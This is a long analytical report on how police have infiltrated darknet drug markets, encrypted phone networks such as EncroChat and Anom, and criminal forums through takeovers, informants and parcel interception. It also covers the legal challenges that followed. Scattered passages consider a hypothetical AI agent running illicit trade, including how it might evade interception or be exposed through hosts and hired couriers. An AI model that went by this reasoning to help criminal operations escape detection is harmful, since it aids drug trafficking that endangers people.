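The small number of vendors from Hansa is weaker evidence than it looks. AlphaBay supposedly had about eleven times as many vendors as Hansa. Roughly 110 vendors came from AlphaBay alone, so if Hansa's vendors had behaved the same way, about ten would have come from Hansa alone, compared with the actual figure of about four. The study would also have missed any Hansa vendors who already had Dream accounts, as some may have.

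The timing is stronger evidence. Around 22 July, just after the announcement, the number of identifiable vendors arriving from Hansa stopped growing, while vendors with no known history kept appearing. A few of these had clearly tried to hide an old identity and failed, for example by registering a new PGP key with an old email address. But nobody can tell how many of the others were experienced vendors using new identities and how many were beginners who saw an opportunity when two large markets closed.

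Among the 131 vendors with a known past, two-thirds had changed neither their name nor their key. A fifth had changed only their key, 8 per cent only their name, and 6 per cent both. (NL Times' *Dark web bust has drug dealers worried* (2017), which covered an early version of the research, reports that more vendors changed their names than their keys.) The study stopped after two months. The search engine closed that December, so nobody can repeat the study in the same way.

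*Identifying key players in dark web marketplaces* (Fonseca dos Reis, Teytelboym and colleagues, 2023) covers a longer period, using 40 million bitcoin transactions from 31 markets between 2011 and 2021. Buyers and sellers were inferred from the pattern of payments. After the two closures, the number of sellers active on several markets at once fell by 97 per cent, and it was still low when the data ended more than three years later. These sellers typically earned the most. Buyers recovered quickly, and more of them began using several markets, perhaps to avoid depending on one.

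A fall of 97 per cent is far larger than anything in the other studies, but it cannot be credited to the Hansa takeover alone, because AlphaBay closed in the same month and the data do not separate the two effects. The method also relies on recognising the same seller in different markets. If sellers responded by keeping a separate wallet for each market, or by moving to Monero, they would disappear from the count while still selling drugs.

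Bradley and Stringhini studied Reddit discussions from before and after the news of police involvement. Before the news, only 9 of 132 comments about future trading (7 per cent) came from people who planned to stop or take a break. Afterwards it was about 15 per cent, but a large majority still meant to carry on, some of them only in small deals with vendors they trusted. People had first worried mainly about lost money, but now they worried about what the police knew. They also struggled to agree on a new market, because Hansa had been the favourite after AlphaBay and the next favourite might be a police operation too. The comments don't establish whether these people really traded or did what they said.

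The Dutch had wanted to create that kind of distrust, and for a while it seems to have affected Dream Market. According to IBTimes UK's *Illegal goods for sale on dark web markets see boost*, Elad Ben-Meir of the security company Cyberint said that rumours of police control there were making vendors and buyers more afraid. Dream still gained more than 60 new forum users a day from July, up from about 20, and became the largest market. Nicolas Christin, who studies darknet markets at Carnegie Mellon University, told WIRED that the operation caused a lot of short-term upheaval but that he did not know whether it lasted.

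Together, the studies suggest that the takeover made sellers more cautious than an ordinary closure would have, but had little lasting effect on buyers. It did not end large markets. WIRED's *He Escaped the Dark Web's Biggest Bust. Now He's Back* (2021) reports that AlphaBay's second-in-command, whom police never caught, resurfaced in 2021. Fares's *An archetypal drug market* describes how users of Archetyp quickly regrouped on rival sites after police closed it in June 2025.

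### Police as drug-market operators

For almost four weeks the Dutch police ran Hansa, a market for heroin, cocaine and other drugs, and by their own account they ran it better than its founders had. Many Reddit users called this hypocritical. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but others criticized the police too. Pixel Envy's *Inside the Investigation That Took Down AlphaBay and Hansa* notes how little thought the investigators seemed to have given to the thousands of sales they made possible.

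Ras answered that the sales "would have taken place anyway", on a different market. The research on closures mostly supports him, since regular users tend to find a new market within days. Haandrikman added that her team watched for large quantities going to one place so it could alert police in other countries. The police also had court permission, and undercover investigations often let some crime continue while officers collect evidence.

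Ras's argument is weaker for fentanyl, the opioid behind many overdose deaths. It was the only drug that Hansa banned under police control, on 18 July, two days before the site closed. Haandrikman said the moderators had started the discussion and the police had agreed with them. If fentanyl was dangerous enough to ban, the police could have banned it in June. They may have feared that a sudden change of policy would look suspicious, but when the ban came, about half of the Reddit comments on it supported it, and some users thought it would make Hansa less of a target for the police.

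If buyers go elsewhere, as Ras's reasoning implies, closing Hansa prevented few purchases, and the arrests, the data and the loss of trust have to justify running it. The police had known the administrators' names since the previous autumn and left the market open for months while they searched for its servers, so those benefits have to outweigh more than 27 days of trade.

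## EncroChat and Anom: phone networks read by the police

Dutch police could read messages on Hansa because users let the market encrypt them. Criminals who bought special encrypted phones depended on their supplier even more, because one company provided the handset, the software and the network. In 2020 French police got into one of these services, EncroChat. The FBI secretly had access to another, Anom, from the start.

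### What EncroChat sold

EncroChat sold modified smartphones for about €1,000 each. A six-month subscription with worldwide coverage and round-the-clock support cost another €1,500, according to *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) by Eurojust, the agency through which prosecutors in EU countries work together. Messages could delete themselves from the recipient's phone. A special PIN erased everything on the device, and the reseller or help desk could also erase it remotely. Eurojust estimates that more than 60,000 people used the service, many of them in countries that produce or import drugs and in centres of money laundering.

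Subscribers could write only to each other, which kept less secure phones out of their conversations. But every conversation ran on one company's software, so a single weakness could expose them all. Investigators also had less sorting to do, because few law-abiding people would pay €4,000 for a phone and a year's service. Police who found a way into an ordinary messaging app would have to pick out a few criminals among millions of other people. French gendarmes started investigating the company in 2017 because they kept finding its phones during operations against organised crime.

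### Three months of messages

The gendarmes discovered that EncroChat operated through servers in France. According to Computer Weekly's *Germany European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat*, the servers were at a commercial data centre in Roubaix. Eurojust says only that investigators eventually placed a "technical device" that got past the encryption. Partouche and Berthélémy (2024), a Paris lawyer and a policy adviser at the digital rights group EDRi, call the device spyware. Encryption protects a message as it travels between phones, but both phones have to display it in readable form. Spyware on a phone can copy the text at that point without breaking the encryption.

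The police were reading EncroChat messages by March 2020. In April France and the Netherlands formed a joint investigation team, and Europol analysed the data and sent nearly 700 intelligence packages to other countries. Cybersecurity Help's *2020 EncroChat shutdown led to over 6,500 arrests, seizure of €900M* reports that on 13 June EncroChat realised its network had been compromised and told all its users to get rid of their phones immediately. The warning ended the collection, but the police kept the messages they had already copied.

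### Anom: the police as supplier

In 2018 the FBI shut down Phantom Secure, a Canadian company that also sold encrypted phones to criminals. Its customers, who numbered more than 10,000 by one estimate reported in *How a Fake FBI-Encrypted Device Ensnared Criminals Around the World* (Farivar, 2021), needed a new supplier. According to Motherboard, a former seller of Phantom Secure's phones became a confidential source for the FBI and offered the agency Anom, a company still in development.

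The fullest account of what followed comes from a man whom a German court convicted based on his Anom messages. *Keine verfassungsrechtlichen Bedenken gegen die Verwertbarkeit von ANOM-Chatdaten als Beweismittel* (2025), a decision of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG), summarises his account, which he assembled from FBI memoranda, German police notes and American court filings. According to this account, the FBI paid the source and offered the possibility of a lighter sentence. The source's distributors first sold the phones to criminal groups in Australia, where sales depended on personal trust, and from the summer of 2019 they sold them worldwide. The phones could only exchange messages, pictures and recordings with other Anom phones, and could not make calls or browse the internet.

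Whenever a user pressed "send", the app also created a hidden second message containing a copy of the first and extra data about it, as Balani explains in *AN0M in the High Court* (2026). The copies went to a server outside the United States and from there to the FBI.

Anom's distributors trusted the product. They advertised it as "Built by criminals for criminals" and remotely erased phones that police had seized, but the FBI already had copies of the messages. Demand grew after police announced in July 2020 that they had broken into EncroChat. It grew much faster in March 2021, when the FBI and prosecutors in San Diego shut down Sky Global, the company behind a rival service called Sky ECC. *FBI's Encrypted Phone Platform Infiltrated Hundreds of Criminal Syndicates* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California) reports both increases. As with AlphaBay and Hansa, closing one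 service sent customers to another that the police could already read.

In June 2021, police around the world searched more than 700 places and arrested more than 500 people within about two days. The table compares the results of the two operations. The EncroChat figures come from Eurojust (June 2023), and the Anom figures come from *All Extradited Distributors of ANOM Hardened Encrypted Devices Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of California, February 2025).

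| | EncroChat | Anom |
|---|---|---|
| How police gained access | Broke into an existing service | Worked with the source who created it |
| Size | More than 60,000 users | More than 12,000 phones |
| Messages | More than 115 million | More than 27 million |
| Arrests | 6,558 | About 1,200 |
| Cocaine seized | 103.5 tonnes | More than 12 tons |
| Money seized or frozen | About €894 million, including €740 million in cash | $58 million |

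Breaking into EncroChat gave police far more material in about three months than Anom produced in more than two years, because EncroChat already had a customer base. The police could run Anom for longer because no independent company could notice an intrusion and warn the users.

Police made about one arrest for every nine EncroChat users and one for every ten Anom phones. These ratios are rough because some of the people arrested may never have had one of the phones. Partouche and Berthélémy also give a lower figure for EncroChat, 32,000 users in 122 countries, which would mean about one arrest for every five users. The higher figure may count everyone who subscribed, and the lower one only those whose messages the police obtained. On any of these counts, the ratio of arrests to users is much higher than at Hansa, where most users were presumably small buyers. The phone networks' users were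 more often organising the trade, and they wrote about it at length.

### From a screen name to a person

After obtaining the messages, police still had to connect each account to a person, and users made this easier because they trusted the phones. 404 Media's *Sellers of Anom, the FBI's Secret Backdoored Phone, Plead Guilty* quotes court records in which one of the distributors wrote, "If you really want to be secure there is only one word. ANOM."

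Users sent each other photographs of drugs, including hundreds of kilograms of cocaine hidden among pineapples and bananas. Police can use a picture like that to work out which shipment to look for, then watch who collects it. Alexander Dmitrienko, who sold Anom phones from Spain, offered another distributor the use of his Delaware company to launder money. Shane Ngakuru, who sold them from Thailand, arranged for someone to collect cash in Sydney and told people which Thai accounts to pay into. Companies and bank accounts have records, and someone has to collect cash in person.

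Once police have a likely name, a search can confirm it. In June 2020 police in Northern Ireland identified Joseph Kearney as the user of an encrypted phone and went to his home, where they found more than £250,000 in cash, cannabis, a banknote counter and documents that appeared to list drug deals. In October 2026, more than six years after EncroChat closed, a Belfast court sentenced him to four and a half years, according to 4ni's *Dunmurry Man Jailed For EncroChat-Linked Drugs Offences* (2026).

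Other prosecutions have rested on little except the messages. A Mannheim court had given the man who complained to the German Constitutional Court six and a half years for drug dealing, based almost entirely on Anom chats it attributed to him. An appeal court later sent part of the sentence back because Germany had changed its cannabis law. The Mannheim judges authenticated the messages by reading federal police reports on how the data had been collected and passed on. A defendant in such a case who cannot find out how the police got the messages has very little left to contest.

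### Challenges in court

The French operation collected messages from phones in many countries, and prosecutors in other countries wanted to use them. German police downloaded their share from a Europol server, according to eucrim's *ECJ Ruled in EncroChat Case*. Germany's top criminal court approved the use of this evidence in March 2022, but a regional court in Berlin had doubts and referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. A German prosecutor had asked France for the data, although collecting it inside Germany would have required a court order. The Berlin judges also asked whether police could lawfully intercept every handset in an area without concrete evidence against individual users, Computer Weekly reported.

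The Court of Justice ruled in April 2024 that a prosecutor may, under certain conditions, request evidence that another member state has already gathered (Court of Justice of the European Union's *EncroChat* (2024)). It also ruled that national courts must disregard evidence that police obtained in breach of the EU's rules on such requests if the defendant cannot comment on it and it is likely to weigh heavily in the verdict (reprinted in Lawyers Week's *EncroChat*).

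Secrecy was a bigger problem with Anom. The server that collected the copies was in an EU country that the FBI refused to name because it had promised confidentiality, so defendants could not see the court orders that supposedly authorised the collection there. The Mannheim defendant argued that German judges presumed foreign authorities had followed the law, and that he could never rebut this because the procedure was a "black box". He also argued that the FBI had moved the collection abroad to avoid American rules that would have required a judge's approval. The US Justice Department had told the Germans that those rules did not apply, since the operation monitored nobody in the United States and used no telecommunications equipment there.

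Germany's top criminal court accepted Anom evidence in January 2025. That September the Constitutional Court declined to hear the defendant's complaint because he had not shown in enough detail how the courts might have violated his rights. According to heise online's *Constitutional complaint against evaluation of the fake app AN0M inadmissible*, the Constitutional Court assumes, when in doubt, that American authorities respect the rule of law. Althaus and Samek (2025), in *Vertrauen statt Rechtsstaat*, object that this kind of trust replaces judicial oversight. They note that the court published its decision only days after important new facts about the operation had come out, and they point to a Lithuanian judge's role in the operation. Their criticism seems fair, because the court expected details from a defendant who had no access to most of them.

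A US court in San Diego refused to exclude the Anom evidence against eight extradited distributors, ruling that the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches did not cover them. All eight had pleaded guilty by February 2025. 404 Media reported that the government had been preparing to name the source at their trial, but the pleas made a trial unlikely.

Australian police had made more than 390 arrests when defendants began to dispute whether the Anom messages were admissible, according to iTnews' *High Court upholds retrospective legal fix for AN0M surveillance sting*. In 2024 Parliament passed an act confirming that the police had obtained the messages lawfully. Two defendants argued that the act interfered with the courts' powers, but the High Court unanimously upheld it in October 2025 (High Court of Australia's *CD & Anor v The Commonwealth of Australia* (2025)).

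In October 2026, Austria's Constitutional Court held that criminal courts may use chats decrypted by foreign authorities (Verfassungsgerichtshof's *Ausland Chats Beweismittel*). Sven Thorstensen, a defence lawyer with two similar cases before the court, writes in APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026) that the evidence is still inadmissible if collecting it violated fundamental rights, and that the Austrian Supreme Court must now decide whether it did.

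A court in Catanzaro, Italy, excluded all the Sky ECC chats that France had supplied, which French police had intercepted at Roubaix from June 2019. According to *SkyECC Evidence Excluded in Italy* (2026), an article by the defence law firm Joint Defense Team, the defendants could not challenge the collection in either country. Italian judges could not review what French police had done, and French courts would not hear people on trial in Italy.

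The EU's Court of Justice is considering the same gap in a case brought by a man convicted in Germany. The question is whether France must give people prosecuted elsewhere a way to contest Sky ECC evidence, and EU governments disagree (Joint Defense Team's *SkyECC before the CJEU* (2026)). Andrea Biondi, the court's Advocate General, has advised that those people should in principle have the same remedies in France as defendants there. He did not say the interception was unlawful, or that courts must automatically exclude the evidence when no remedy exists. The judges often follow such advice but have not yet ruled, according to Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026). Even if they agree with Biondi, it is unclear whether France would have to disclose technical details of the hack.

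Most courts have so far let prosecutors use the messages, and the main dispute in Europe is now about where a defendant can challenge them. If police intercepted an AI agent's messages and used them to prosecute the people who worked for it, those people could raise the same objections.

### A tool that users could not inspect

Both police operations relied on traffickers' need to talk to each other. A large drug shipment needs a supplier, a buyer, transport and someone to move the money, often in different countries. These people could not check what their phones did with their messages, so they relied on what the sellers told them. The sellers could not check either. Seyyed Hossein Hosseini, an Anom distributor, told colleagues about weaknesses in Sky ECC and another rival service while the FBI was copying his own messages.

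An AI agent that did most of these jobs itself would have fewer conversations for police to intercept. It might also be better than Hosseini at examining software. It could choose an encryption program with published code, read the code before using it and encrypt its own messages, which would make it harder to trick the way police tricked Anom's customers.

But the agent would still run on somebody's computer. A hosting company that controls the machine may be able to read its memory, including messages the agent has not yet encrypted. If the agent relies on a model that another company runs, that company receives whatever text the agent submits. With either company's cooperation, police could read the agent's messages much as they read those on EncroChat. And if the agent hired a courier, its instructions would have to be readable on the courier's phone.

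## Incognito Market and earlier cases: informants and turned insiders

The FBI had an informant on the staff of Incognito Market, a darknet drug market that ran from October 2020 to March 2024. This put police in a more awkward position than the source behind Anom had. Hardly anyone was using the Anom phone when the source brought it to the FBI, but Incognito was a busy market that kept selling drugs while the informant worked there.

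### How the FBI identified "Pharaoh"

Incognito sold more than $105 million worth of drugs through 1,800 vendors and had over 400,000 buyer accounts, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *“Incognito Market” Owner Sentenced To 30 Years*. It took 5 per cent of every sale, and customers paid through the market's own "bank", so its staff controlled users' money. Rui-Siang Lin, a Taiwanese programmer who called himself Pharaoh, took over as its leader in early 2022, when he was about 20. He soon lifted his predecessor's ban on opioids, except for fentanyl and related drugs. He later worked for the Taiwanese government in St Lucia, where he taught the police a four-day course on cybercrime and cryptocurrency while running the market.

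Mark Rubins, an officer on an FBI task force, set out the evidence against Lin in *United States of America v. Rui-Siang Lin*, a criminal complaint from January 2024. Undercover officers started buying drugs on the site in April 2022, and from that July the FBI copied several of its servers. One server held the market's bitcoin wallets. The public ledger showed that these wallets had sent about $3.4 million to another wallet, often in round amounts such as 1 or 5 bitcoin, which looked more like somebody's profits than payments for goods.

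Lin himself connected that wallet to his pseudonym. In May 2023 he complained on a forum that a currency-swapping service had confiscated a bitcoin he had sent it about an hour before. The ledger recorded a transfer of exactly one bitcoin from the wallet to the service 52 minutes before his post. The same wallet had also helped pay for four internet domains. One promoted Incognito, and Lin had registered another in his own name, with his phone number and an address in Taipei.

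Lin had tried to hide the source of his money by swapping bitcoin for Monero, but the amounts and times of the transactions revealed it. In July 2021 the wallet sent bitcoin to a swapping service, which converted it into 6.7681 Monero. An exchange account that Lin had opened with his driving licence received exactly that amount of Monero 21 minutes after the bitcoin left the wallet.

His Google searches were further evidence. He looked up card games and dice animations shortly before the market opened a casino. In July 2022, 48 minutes after the FBI took a server offline to copy it, someone using Lin's account searched for "pm2 crashed". PM2 is a program that keeps web applications running. Lin had also emailed himself a diagram of a darknet market in March 2020, seven months before Incognito opened.

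In March 2024 Lin closed the market and stole at least $1 million of his users' deposits. He then threatened to publish their purchases and cryptocurrency addresses unless they paid him. American agents arrested him that May at John F. Kennedy Airport in New York while he was travelling to Singapore, according to The Record's *Taiwanese national sentenced to 30 years for running darknet Incognito Market*. The U.S. Department of Justice announced the charges in *Incognito Market Owner Arrested*. He pleaded guilty in December 2024, and in February 2026 Judge Colleen McMahon sentenced him to 30 years in prison.

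### What the FBI's source did

Rubins does not mention an informant. The public learned about the source from defence filings, which WIRED reported and which Barrientos, in *FBI Asset Ran Dark Web Drug Empire While Fentanyl Deaths Mounted*, summarises. (Barrientos repeats some of the defence's claims as fact and gives the wrong month for the sentencing, so his details need some caution.)

The defence alleged that the source had helped run Incognito for nearly two years as Lin's partner, approving vendors, settling disputes and handling 95 per cent of the market's transactions. In November 2023 users reported hospitalisations and near-fatal overdoses from one vendor's drugs, but the vendor stayed on the site and processed more than 1,000 orders. "The government had the ability to mitigate the harm—and didn't do it," said Noam Biale, one of Lin's lawyers.

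Prosecutors did not deny that the FBI had a source inside the market, but said that the source was following Lin's orders and that the FBI needed the source's help to identify him. McMahon was sceptical too, and asked why the FBI had let the market run for so long after getting inside it. But she told Lin that this was the most serious drug crime she had seen in 27.5 years, and his sentence suggests she did not think the FBI's role excused much of it.

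The 95 per cent figure could mean that the source personally handled nearly every transaction, or only that nearly every transaction took place while the source worked there. The second reading is plausible because Incognito did most of its business late. Rubins's figures show that users had deposited about $84 million by early January 2024, and 96 per cent of it arrived in 2022 and 2023. Almost anyone who worked there in those two years was therefore present for nearly all of the trade, whatever they controlled.

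There is evidence for both descriptions of the source's role. Rubins writes that Lin made the final decisions on vendors and disputes, which supports the prosecutors. According to the defence, the source argued on free-market grounds for dropping the ban on fentanyl, and Lin kept the ban after rigging a user poll. An employee who merely took orders would probably not have argued with the boss about policy, but Lin won the argument. The source may have been playing a part, but it is still uncomfortable that an FBI informant argued for allowing fentanyl.

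The ban did not work. In September 2022 a 27-year-old from Arkansas died after taking fake oxycodone from the market. In February 2023 Rubins ordered two pills on the site, and they tested positive for fentanyl, as did two more of his purchases that November and December. So the FBI knew more than a year before Incognito closed that vendors there were selling fentanyl, some of it disguised as other drugs.

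Prosecutors' need to identify Lin explains some of the delay, but it explains the last few months less well, because officers already had a suspect when they followed him through Toronto airport on 3 November 2023. They still had to gather evidence and wait until they could arrest him, and a sudden closure might have warned him. But none of this obviously required leaving a vendor in place after customers had reported overdoses. The market's rules allowed staff to remove vendors who attracted many complaints, although Lin could presumably have overruled the source.

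Meanwhile the market was growing quickly. The order database contained about 225,000 orders when the FBI copied it in August 2023, and by the time Lin closed the site there had been more than 640,000. Nearly two-thirds of the orders came in the last seven months. Research on earlier closures suggests that most regular buyers would probably have moved to another market if the FBI had closed this one. But that market might not have had a police informant on its staff who could see the complaints.

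### An arrested member: Albert Gonzalez

Police had been recruiting people inside online criminal groups for two decades by then. Shadowcrew was a forum where about 4,000 members traded stolen card numbers and forged documents. In 2003 New York police arrested Albert Gonzalez, one of its leading members, while he was withdrawing cash from an ATM with other people's card details. He agreed to work for the Secret Service, a US agency that investigates payment fraud.

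Gonzalez kept his position on the forum and persuaded other members to connect through a private network that he said was safe, but the Secret Service was monitoring it. In October 2004 police arrested 28 people in the United States and abroad, and Shadowcrew closed.

The members trusted the network because they trusted Gonzalez, who had earned that trust by committing crimes with them. An undercover officer would have taken a long time to build the same reputation. But the Secret Service also relied on him, and he kept stealing while he worked for it. Over the following years he led a group that broke into the systems of retailers and payment companies, including TJX and Heartland, and took well over 100 million card numbers. He received a 20-year prison sentence in 2010.

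### An undercover administrator: DarkMarket

DarkMarket, another forum for card thieves, had an administrator who was an FBI agent rather than an informant. The agent, Keith Mularski, joined under the name Master Splyntr and posed as a spammer. In *Keith Mularski*, an interview with Williams (2026), he explains that police often struggled to identify the people behind screen names, even when they advertised openly. He thought an agent on the forums could get closer.

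Fordham University's *A Haven for Credit Thieves Goes Dark* describes how Mularski took advantage of a hacking war between the leaders of competing forums. One night in October 2006, a rival forum called Carder's Market was bombarding DarkMarket with spam. Mularski told DarkMarket's leader, a British hacker known as JiLsi, that he was good at hiding websites from the police and had servers ready. JiLsi replied, "Let's move it, bro," according to KUNC's *The FBI Agent Who Became a Black Market Mogul* (2011). Mills explains in *FBI Agent Reflects On Cybercriminal Role* that the forum then ran on a server Mularski controlled from his office in Pittsburgh.

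As an administrator, Mularski could track who logged in and read their messages to each other. ITBusiness.ca's *Undercover FBI agent infiltrates identity theft ring* recounts how his team used this access to arrest the leaders over more than a year. German police arrested Markus Kellerer, known as Matrix001, in May 2007, and British police arrested JiLsi a few months later. By the end, most of the original leaders were in custody and Mularski was in charge. The FBI (2008) counted 56 arrests when it announced the operation in October 2008, and the total later passed 60.

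The FBI used its own agent here, so it did not have to offer an informant a shorter sentence or worry that he was still stealing cards. But it had to wait for JiLsi to trust the agent, and the operation took two years. An AI agent that has to rent servers from strangers could make the same mistake as JiLsi, especially if it was under attack and needed a new host quickly.

### A leader who changed sides: Hector Monsegur

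In the spring and summer of 2011, a small hacking group called LulzSec attacked Sony Pictures, the US Senate's website and many other targets. The FBI identified its best-known member, Sabu, as Hector Monsegur, an unemployed New Yorker who was raising two young cousins. Agents visited his apartment in June, and he agreed almost immediately to help them.

For the next nine months Monsegur kept talking to other hackers as Sabu while the FBI recorded the conversations. The others already treated him as a leader, so he did not have to win their confidence. The people he helped convict included Jeremy Hammond, who received ten years for breaking into Stratfor, a private intelligence company. Prosecutors credited Monsegur with helping to prevent or limit at least 300 attacks. In 2014 a judge sentenced him to the seven months he had already spent in jail, although the sentencing guidelines had recommended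 more than 21 years.

### ElonmuskWHM: a service taken over for its customers

Police are sometimes more interested in an insider's customers than in his colleagues. A money launderer called ElonmuskWHM advertised on White House Market, a darknet market, and exchanged criminals' cryptocurrency for cash. He mailed the cash in envelopes hidden inside children's books. The FBI identified him as Anurag Pramod Murarka, an Indian man of about 30. It lured him to the United States by approving his visa application and quietly arrested him in 2023, according to 404 Media's *‘Elon Musk’ Was a Prolific Money Launderer for Hackers and Drug Traffickers*.

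The FBI then ran Murarka's business for nearly a year. Customers who thought they were still dealing with him kept sending cryptocurrency and asking for cash, which gave investigators a chance to identify them. Before and after the takeover, investigators connected the service with drug traffickers in Miami, a knifepoint robbery in San Francisco and several large hacking cases. One suspect was an alleged member of Scattered Spider, the group behind an attack on the casino company MGM Resorts.

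This was a covert takeover like the one at Hansa, but it was much smaller and had a different kind of customer. People who need to turn large amounts of cryptocurrency into cash are likely to matter more to investigators than someone buying a few grams of cannabis, and they have to provide a place to receive the cash. The method also affected people outside the business, since investigators sought information about everyone who had watched a certain YouTube video during an eight-day period, according to Gizmodo's *The FBI Hijacked and Ran a Dark Web Money Laundering Operation*. Murarka was sentenced to 121 months in prison.

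### Why people cooperate

A shorter sentence is probably the strongest inducement to cooperate, at least in the United States, where long sentences leave a lot of room for reductions. The drug charge in Lin's plea carried between ten years and life, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Incognito Market Owner Pleads Guilty*. A co-creator of another darknet market, Empire, got 40 years in October 2026 (U.S. Department of Justice, *Co-Creator of Dark Web Marketplace Sentenced to 40 Years in Federal Prison*, 2026). If a defendant gives substantial help, prosecutors can ask the judge for a sentence below the usual range and even below a legal minimum.

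A cooperation deal only works on somebody who expects to be alive and free later, trusts prosecutors to honor it, and knows something they want. Monsegur knew the other hackers and could still talk to them. A junior moderator who has only seen screen names has less to offer. The information also quickly becomes less useful, because colleagues change their passwords and stop talking once they hear about an arrest. Police therefore have a reason to approach people quietly and ask for a decision at once.

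Fear can make someone cooperate before a lawyer has worked out the likely sentence. Monsegur was afraid of losing his cousins, whom he could not look after from prison. To use such a fear, police need to know what a person is afraid of losing, so they usually have to identify him first. Fear can also keep people silent. Cagatay Evyapan, one of DarkMarket's leaders, kidnapped and tortured a man he believed to be an informant, according to iTnews' *FBI agent discusses big cybercrime bust*. Anonymity gives informants some protection, since colleagues who don't know their names or addresses will find it harder to take revenge.

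Police can exploit a rivalry without arresting or threatening anyone. A person who wants to beat a competitor may inform on him, or may accept help without asking enough questions. JiLsi did the second, without meaning to help the FBI. He wanted to keep his forum online and win the fight with Carder's Market, and Mularski offered him a way to do both. The same approach can work on anyone who cares about status or has a grudge, but police have to know the people well enough to notice the motive.

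Money is the simplest motive for informing, and it was part of the FBI's deal with Anom's source. The Secret Service reportedly paid Gonzalez $75,000 a year. Payment works only if the informant values it more than the income and friendships he gives up, or at least can't keep both. Gonzalez kept stealing while on salary, so the payments bought his help against other people but gave him little reason to stop.

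An AI agent that ran its own market might have no moderators for police to recruit, though police might try to induce the agent itself to cooperate, and whether they could is an open question. Anyone the agent hired would still have all of these motives, and might find it easier to betray a program than a friend.

### What it costs

The harm that police allow while an informant works is hard to measure, both online and offline. DEA agents watched shipments of fentanyl pills in New Mexico between 2023 and 2025 without seizing them, because prosecutors wanted to build bigger cases. Mustian and Goodman (2026) report in *Staggering amounts of fentanyl hit streets as the DEA watched* that hundreds of thousands of pills reached the streets. David Howell, an agent who filed a whistleblower complaint, is certain that people died. He says the agency could claim not to know what had happened to the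 drugs because nobody followed them.

The FBI had much better records at Incognito. Its copies of the database listed the buyer's username, the vendor, the product and the date of every order, but not the buyer's real name. With records like these, police can work out how much a market sold while they watched and could sometimes warn people, so they have less excuse for doing nothing.

Agencies tend to publicise the harm they prevented. The FBI estimates that the DarkMarket operation prevented $70 million in losses. A fair account would also include an estimate of the thefts that members arranged on the forum while the FBI was hosting it. In the ElonmuskWHM operation, the FBI may have directly handed criminals tens of thousands of dollars by running the service, according to 404 Media.

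Informants can also lie, and people who are good at deceiving their colleagues may be good at deceiving the police. Gonzalez is the clearest example. The Secret Service worked with him for years while he committed far larger thefts than those it had caught him for. Closer supervision helps, but it takes staff and does not always succeed. Even Monsegur, whom the FBI watched closely, spent his seven months in jail because he posted online without permission.

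Prosecutors can reduce this risk by using informants to find evidence that does not depend on the informants' word. In Lin's case, the wallets, the exchange account and the Google searches would have identified him whether or not the source was honest. Such evidence is less help to a defendant who wants to know how the police found it, or what else the informant did.

Defendants often say that an informant talked them into the crime. For an entrapment defence in an American court, they must show that the government induced the crime, and the defence fails if prosecutors prove that they were already willing to commit it. Lin had helped to found Incognito and was running it before the FBI made its first purchase there, so the defence would have had little chance. His lawyers instead used the source's role to argue for a shorter sentence.

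Hammond made the more serious complaint that Monsegur, while under FBI supervision, had given him lists of vulnerable websites, including foreign government sites, and asked him to break into them. Hammond was an experienced hacker with an earlier conviction, so he would have struggled to claim that he was unwilling to hack. But if Monsegur chose the targets, Hammond might otherwise have left some of the victims alone.

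## Darknet vendors: intercepted parcels and controlled deliveries

A vendor who works alone has no colleagues to inform on him, but he has to get drugs to strangers, and most darknet vendors use the post. *Use of Postal Service Network to Facilitate Illicit Drug Distribution*, a 2018 audit by the USPS Office of Inspector General, found that 96 of 104 darknet drug sites that named a shipper used the US Postal Service.

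Even when a vendor uses Tor and encryption, somebody has to pack, stamp and hand over a parcel at a particular place and time for almost every sale. *Combating Illicit Drugs in the Mail*, a page by the U.S. Postal Inspection Service (the postal system's police), describes a mother and son in Texas who sold methamphetamine as "Meds4U" and posted about 8,400 parcels. Investigators started tracing the pair from a single parcel stamped with the name of a fictitious company. Police can also order a parcel themselves instead of waiting to find one.

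### Buying, finding and delivering parcels

In a test purchase, undercover officers order drugs to an address they control and use the parcel as evidence against the vendor. Officers who find a parcel in the mail can try to trace either the sender or the recipient, but the return address is often fake, while the delivery address is usually real. In a controlled delivery, police let a parcel known to contain drugs reach its destination and see who accepts it, which is usually the buyer.

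American law treats these methods differently:

| Method | Legal authority needed in the United States | Whom it usually leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Test purchase | No warrant to buy from a willing seller, or to open a parcel addressed to the officers | Vendor |
| Customs inspection | No warrant for almost any parcel arriving from abroad | Recipient |
| Opening a parcel inside the domestic mail | A search warrant or the addressee's consent, except in emergencies such as a leak | Recipient or sender |
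| Controlled delivery | Lawful discovery of the drugs, then a warrant or consent to search the home | Buyer |

Postal inspectors can read the outside of any parcel and let a dog sniff it. If the dog reacts, they can cite the reaction when they ask a judge for a warrant. For a controlled delivery, the judge can also approve a search of the house in advance, on condition that someone there accepts the parcel.

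In December 2018, inspectors in New York State found a fourth parcel addressed to a man whose earlier parcels, from Germany and California, had tested positive for cocaine or heroin. An undercover inspector delivered it with the rest of his mail, according to Wellsville Regional News (2020). Recipients can also expose themselves before delivery by tracking a parcel online. In a Massachusetts case described in Vice's *An Alleged Dark Web Drug Dealer Got Busted by a Fake Mailman*, investigators found that someone had tracked a drug parcel from Hong Kong through the suspect's home internet connection. The Dutch police who ran Hansa collected buyers' addresses without intercepting any parcels, but a controlled delivery also shows who accepts the drugs.

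### The case against "CaliPlugMike"

*Criminal Complaint* (Fitzpatrick, 2021), written by an IRS agent, sets out the prosecution's evidence that Jonathan Turrentine of Sacramento sold drugs under the name CaliPlugMike. No court had tested that evidence when a grand jury indicted him.

In November 2018 inspectors noticed a suspicious parcel from Houston addressed to Turrentine, and a dog reacted to it. When they went to his home, he denied expecting the parcel but let them open it, and they found about 5,000 fake Xanax pills. He was on probation for using California state computers to mine cryptocurrency, so the officers could search his room without a warrant. A computer there was on and showed several darknet vendor accounts and shipping labels for invented eBay shops.

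Nobody sent the pills to a laboratory for more than a year, but parcels with similar labels kept appearing, and postal records showed that Turrentine had bought the postage for two of them. In December 2019 Sacramento investigators learned that officers in Orange County were looking into the death of an 18-year-old who had ordered from CaliPlugMike. Those officers had seized one of the vendor's parcels, and post office cameras showed Turrentine mailing it.

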